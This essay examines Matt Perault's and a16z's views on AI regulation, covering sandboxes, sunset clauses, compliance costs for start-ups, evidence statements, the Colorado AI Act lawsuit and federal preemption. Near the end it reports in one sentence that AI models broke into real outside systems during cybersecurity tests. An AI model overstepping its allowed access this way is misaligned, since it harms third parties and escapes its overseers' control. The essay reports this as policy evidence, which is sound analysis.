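The European Union's AI Act required every member state to have a sandbox by August 2026. In May, when only one of the 27 had a working sandbox, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to move the deadline to August 2027, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* Companies that follow the supervisor's guidance in good faith will not face administrative fines, but they remain liable for any damage they cause. Some critics think that liability will deter companies, the same worry that led Perault to propose a safe harbour. National authorities must report each year on incidents and lessons learned, so Europe may eventually provide the evidence on regulatory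 learning that Britain's sandbox didn't.

US Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it would let AI developers obtain two-year waivers from federal regulations, renewable four times for a maximum of ten years. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would run the programme.

This is very different from the trials Perault proposed. His generative AI bill with Babwah Brennen would give a company at most two years, with an audit committee that includes outsiders. A product could change completely over ten years, and Scott Wallsten's warning about firms fighting to keep temporary rules would apply at each of the four renewals.

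### What happens when a rule expires

Perault's plan relies on legislators reviewing the evidence when a rule is due to expire. The CFPB's policies show that an expiry date can end a programme, and the agency gave reasons related to the programme's performance. But a new president had also taken office, and the new leadership might have dropped the policies regardless of the results.

By contrast, Congress kept most of the temporary powers in the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law it passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The act set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005. The deadline led to a review, with hearings and a long argument over safeguards, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of the provisions permanent and gave the other two a new expiry date. Surveillance is an unusual case because few legislators want to be blamed for an attack that follows a lapse. A trial of chatbot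 liability would put less pressure on them.

Temporary terms can also stay in use informally after a trial ends. Sarro found that Canadian regulators kept using their sandbox arrangements to oversee crypto platforms long after the platforms had officially left the sandbox. Babwah Brennen and Perault note that some Republicans in the United States have argued for sandboxes that relax rules indefinitely.

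Utah now lets a one-year pilot run for up to three years. In February 2026 a committee of the Utah House of Representatives (2026) backed an amendment allowing up to two extensions of each agreement, and the Utah Office of AI Policy now gives that as the limit. Doctronic's first year was due to end in October 2026, and the office had said that it would decide whether to extend the agreement, rather than renew it automatically.

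## Which AI rules does he oppose, and what evidence does he ask for?

Perault opposes most rules on how companies build AI models. He wants governments to punish people and companies that use AI to cause harm, mostly under existing laws. He would add new AI laws only where there is evidence of a risk and the benefits exceed the costs. His case depends largely on the claim that compliance costs hurt start-ups most. That's plausible, but there is less evidence for it than some people who repeat it suggest.

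### Use and development

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer, but legislators don't write separate laws for making hammers. He makes the same point about TCP/IP, the protocol that computers use to exchange data over the internet. Its developers had no special legal duties, and anyone who used it to break the law was still liable.

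He argues that most harmful uses of AI are already illegal, because laws on fraud, civil rights, antitrust and deceptive trade practices have no exception for AI. He therefore wants governments to train prosecutors to bring AI cases and help agencies share information. He thinks rules on development slow down good products along with bad ones. In a June 2025 interview, ITIF's *The Case for Smarter AI Regulation, With Matt Perault*, he called such rules a tax on building AI. He guessed that more than 80% of AI proposals regulate development, though he had not counted.

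The hammer comparison works best when a person decides to do harm. It works less well when an AI agent does something neither its developer nor its user intended, because there may be no culpable user to punish. His interviewer at ITIF, a technology think tank, compared AI regulation to US car-safety regulation, which tells manufacturers how strong a joint must be but not how to weld it. The interviewer meant this to support Perault's view, but a strength standard is an ex ante rule, since it applies before anyone crashes. The closest equivalent for AI would be a test that a model must pass before release, which Perault opposes.

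Perault's main objection seems to be to required procedures, such as impact assessments and audits, whichever company must carry them out. In a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a conversation with his colleague Collin McCune in spring 2026, he called these "paperwork proposals" and doubted that an impact assessment would often prevent fraud. He also objects to Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which put duties on companies that use AI as well as on those that build it, so "use, not development" doesn't quite describe where he draws the line. He would still let a state pass a fraud law aimed specifically at AI.

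### The duties a16z accepts

The firm does accept some rules that apply before any harm occurs. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that developers of base models, the general models on which others build products, publish a set of "AI model facts." These would cover who built the model, its release date, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, the languages it supports and its terms of use. Developers of less powerful models would be exempt, and nobody would have to reveal trade secrets. The duty is modest, since customers would learn nothing from these facts about safety tests or dangerous capabilities.

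The duties towards children go further. Children under 13 would need a parent's consent to use AI services. Providers would have to offer parental controls for teenagers they know to be minors, and explain to them that the system is neither human nor a licensed professional. Providers would also need a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. For catastrophic risks, a16z suggests that a federal technical office test for capabilities such as helping with biological attacks or evading human control.

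In 2026 Perault still called regulating use the cornerstone of the firm's approach, but he was open to more testing. He thought start-ups and large companies might test their models against several benchmarks from CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, so that customers could compare the results. He opposes requiring a certain score before a company can release its model, because he considers that a licence. He fears regulatory capture, with a few large companies shaping the test to suit themselves.

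According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic has since proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. The proposal fits Perault's worry about incumbents writing the rules, but a company that sincerely feared its own technology might propose the same thing.

He also objects to voluntary certification that earns a company legal protection, because a start-up that couldn't manage the process would have to compete without the protection. Two of his own model bills raise a similar problem. The generative AI trial he designed with Babwah Brennen offers relief from enforcement to companies that volunteer, and another of their bills offers voluntary certificates for age checks. He could defend these programmes as temporary, and the trial costs only $1,000 to enter, but a start-up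 in the trial would still have to write a risk plan and answer an audit committee's requests, which takes the kind of legal work he says start-ups can't afford.

### Do compliance costs fall hardest on start-ups?

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to "Little Tech," their name for start-ups. The economic argument is that fixed costs, which stay the same however much a company sells, take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If every developer needs $200,000 of legal work a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company with sales of $2 million, but 0.01% for one with sales of $2 billion.

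According to one widely repeated figure, a start-up's operating margin falls from 13% to -7% when its fixed compliance costs rise by 200%. The Fortune commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) credits this "compliance trap" to Harvard Kennedy School researchers.

The figure is modelled, not measured. It comes from Wu and Liu (2023), in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*, who ran PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle start-up. The Harvard connection is that they also published it in the Kennedy School Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*. They invented a company and calculated what would happen to it:

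| Imaginary start-up | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Gross profit (40% of revenue) | $800,000 | $800,000 |
| Fixed compliance cost | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Variable compliance cost (5% of revenue) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Other expenses | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Operating income | $260,000 | −$140,000 |
| Operating margin | 13% | −7% |

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the assumed starting cost. Fixed compliance costs already take 10% of revenue before they triple. If they started at 2%, or $40,000, tripling them would cut the margin from 21% to 17%, and the company would stay comfortably profitable. The model also assigns the same fixed cost to a company ten times larger, so the smaller company's margin necessarily falls more.

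PerceptIn's real costs are more informative, though they cover only one company and were reported by its executives. Compliance averaged $344,000 per deployment, compared with about $150,000 for research and development. The cases Wu and Liu describe are in China, Europe and Japan, although the Fortune commentary attributes the costs to American rules. In China, the company spent $300,000 a year on testing, partly because no standards existed. Wu and Liu blame the lack of a standard framework and propose an agency like the Food and Drug Administration to judge whether AI products are ethical and legal. Perault would presumably reject that remedy. He doesn't use their figure in his 2025 and 2026 essays on state AI laws.

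His own evidence comes mainly from Europe's privacy law, the GDPR. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), which Perault wrote with his a16z colleague Jai Ramaswamy, cites a study in which small companies' profits fell by 12% after the law, against less than 5% for large companies. Perault also told ITIF that a competition-law scholar had described many studies in which the GDPR reduced venture investment and start-up creation, and none that found the opposite. That is a second-hand summary, but the profit figures support the idea that a broad rule can hurt small firms more than large ones. They are weaker evidence about a law that exempts small firms.

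Laws on the most powerful models often do exempt them. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, applied only above a threshold based on training costs. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that a developer in another state could still be liable if someone else used its model in New York, and that an open-source developer can't prevent such use. They add that New York amended the bill to cover models trained on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation.

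This reply is mostly about geography rather than size. A start-up below the threshold has no duties under the act, wherever people use its model. The better argument is that a start-up could suffer indirectly if a larger developer stopped releasing an open model its product depends on, or could cross the threshold as it grew. Those are real drawbacks, but nobody seems to have measured them. Since a16z exempts less powerful models from its own disclosure proposal, it evidently thinks an exemption can solve at least part of the problem.

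AI may also reduce the cost of compliance. *Automated Compliance* (2026) proposes rules that take effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with them, which would help start-ups in particular. This approach would suit reporting and record-keeping rules better than rules that stop a company from releasing its model.

### "The Evidence Gap"

Perault's most detailed request for evidence concerns the courts. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states, and courts infer from this a limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, on state laws that burden such trade. Under one part of this doctrine, Pike balancing (named after a 1970 Supreme Court case), a judge asks whether a law's burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive relative to its local benefits.

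The Supreme Court made such challenges harder in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs. Farmers could change all their farms, keep separate herds for California or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers have fewer choices, because they can't easily keep a model out of one state. Many also offer free products, so they have no price to raise. Perault and Ramaswamy admit that a court might see free access as just a business choice.

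In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) point out that judges rarely have the data to do this balancing. They propose attaching an evidence statement to every state AI law before it is enacted. In it, legislators would estimate the law's costs, describe the harm and how common it is, estimate how much the law would reduce it, and explain why they rejected less burdensome options. Every six to twelve months, a government office would check whether the predicted costs and benefits had appeared. Companies could voluntarily report their compliance costs, including through an anonymous federal website. States could also run sandboxes and policy experiments, and publish the results on the same schedule.

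Suppose a state wants yearly bias audits of hiring software. Legislators estimate that the audits will cost out-of-state vendors $9.5 million a year and prevent 2,000 wrongful rejections of job applicants in the state. A judge can then calculate that each prevented rejection costs those vendors $4,750. Without the statement, the judge would have to guess. The calculation doesn't settle whether $4,750 is "clearly excessive." Ramaswamy and Perault acknowledge that judges get little help from the doctrine on that question, and they suggest training judges in cost-benefit analysis.

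In the proposal, the two ask for evidence of benefits as well as costs, and they say better records could help some laws survive. They want state attorneys general to document what their states' laws achieve. They also say the statements should not become a barrier to legislating. Perault said in the 2026 conversation that he was surprised when some specialists in AI law pushed back.

Their concern has some basis. Companies know what they spend on lawyers and gain from reporting a high figure, and outsiders can't easily check an anonymous report. Benefits are often harms that didn't happen, which nobody can report. Federal analysts would examine the state laws that the attorney general or commerce secretary had identified as burdensome, so a hostile administration could choose its targets. If legislatures gathered only the easiest evidence to find, judges would probably see the costs more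 clearly than the benefits.

For example, in October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce complained that Colorado had provided no quantitative analysis of what its new AI rules would cost businesses, and asked the state to publish one (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). By the standard in *The Evidence Gap*, Colorado should also estimate how many people the rules would protect.

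### Colorado and Congress in December 2026

Colorado might have given the courts their first real chance to weigh a state AI law in this way. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the state's 2024 act, which aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI relied on the dormant Commerce Clause and constitutional rights such as free speech. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and a magistrate judge suspended enforcement on April 27.

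Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled on those claims. The new version relies mainly on notices to consumers and takes effect on January 1, 2027. EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation, says in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the change may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. The suspension also covers the new law, as LawFuel explains, and lasts until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that the suspension was still in force.

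Congress could settle much of the argument through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Under the firm's roadmap, Congress would regulate model development and states would punish harmful uses within their borders. Perault says this would leave states more room than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that failed in Congress in 2025, because states could still pass laws aimed specifically at AI-related harm.

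As of late November 2026, no federal statute preempted state AI laws. EPIC disputes that the president or the Federal Trade Commission can override them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), which lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed commission statement. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, now wants to let states keep stronger protections, and Democrats take over the House in January. A separate House draft from June would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That time limit would fit Perault's older argument that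 lawmakers should revisit rules made under uncertainty.

### Who should have to prove what?

The most serious objection to Perault's position is that waiting for evidence can be very dangerous if the harm is severe or irreversible. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 95% chance that five years would pass without one, even with no safeguard. Annual reviews of a safeguard that prevented the disaster would therefore show its costs but probably no benefit.

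This is a strong argument against demanding proof of past harm, but Perault doesn't clearly demand that. Legislators could put a risk estimate in an evidence statement, and Ramaswamy and Perault ask them to state how uncertain it is. Legislators could multiply the chance of a disaster by the damage it would do and compare the result with the cost of prevention. A credible estimate is hard to find because the companies hold most of the relevant information.

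A second problem is that he opposes many rules that make developers publish test results or report incidents, even though such rules can produce the evidence he wants. He and Ramaswamy answer that a dangerous developer could complete the paperwork and still release a harmful product, and that small companies might neglect ordinary safety problems while they assess unlikely catastrophes. They also say it isn't clear that such procedures improve safety.

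If nobody knows whether the procedures work, his own method could be used to find out. A state could require incident reports from the largest developers for three years, count how many reveal problems that regulators didn't know about, and let the requirement expire unless legislators renewed it. Start-ups would be exempt, so his objection to burdening them wouldn't apply. But he told McCune that they would strongly oppose federal rules like California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

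Regulating only the use of AI also misses harm that happens before a model is released. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, with no customer involved. Perault could say that existing laws on negligence or computer crime should apply to the developer. Those laws might compensate a victim afterwards, but a rule on how to isolate models during testing might prevent the break-in, and that rule would regulate development.

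### From UNC to a16z

In 2022, before Perault joined a16z, he and Andrew Keane Woods called for trials and cost-benefit analyses of technology bills. *The Evidence Gap* includes both. Perault told ITIF that while at Duke and UNC, he was frustrated by how few academics tested whether technology rules worked.

His emphasis has changed, though. At UNC he presented experiments as a way to help Congress pass laws when neither side could predict the effects. At a16z he treats rules on development as harmful unless someone shows otherwise, and he focuses his argument on start-ups. His 2022 proposal would have required companies that joined a trial to share their data. He now asks companies to report compliance costs voluntarily, and he opposes many duties to disclose risks.

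Critics think the firm's financial interests motivate this position. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, says a16z is spending tens of millions of dollars to influence AI rules and helped launch a $100 million political fund. His group, the Midas Project, surveyed 18 of the firm's investments and accused many of the companies of breaking or evading consumer protections. Mike Masnick of Techdirt wrote in June 2026 that the Little Tech agenda had always seemed insincere because the firm's co-founder, Marc Andreessen, sits on Meta's board.

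Perault answers that few other organisations speak for start-ups. He also says that a16z's funds last at least ten years, so the firm would lose money if people came to fear AI after a short boom. That gives a16z a reason to want some regulation, but it could still profit from rules that leave the public with too much of the risk. Perault has said that he works most closely with start-ups large enough to have policy or legal staff, so he may hear less from the smallest companies he wants to protect.

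The arguments can be right or wrong whatever the motive behind them, and anyone can check the arithmetic on fixed costs or read a state's exemption for small developers. The motive matters more when Perault relies on private information. For example, he says that a16z once warned a portfolio company about a state bill that would essentially have put it out of business, and that the company hadn't been following the bill. He names neither the company nor the bill, so outsiders can't tell whether the threat was real or whether a small-company exemption would have removed it.
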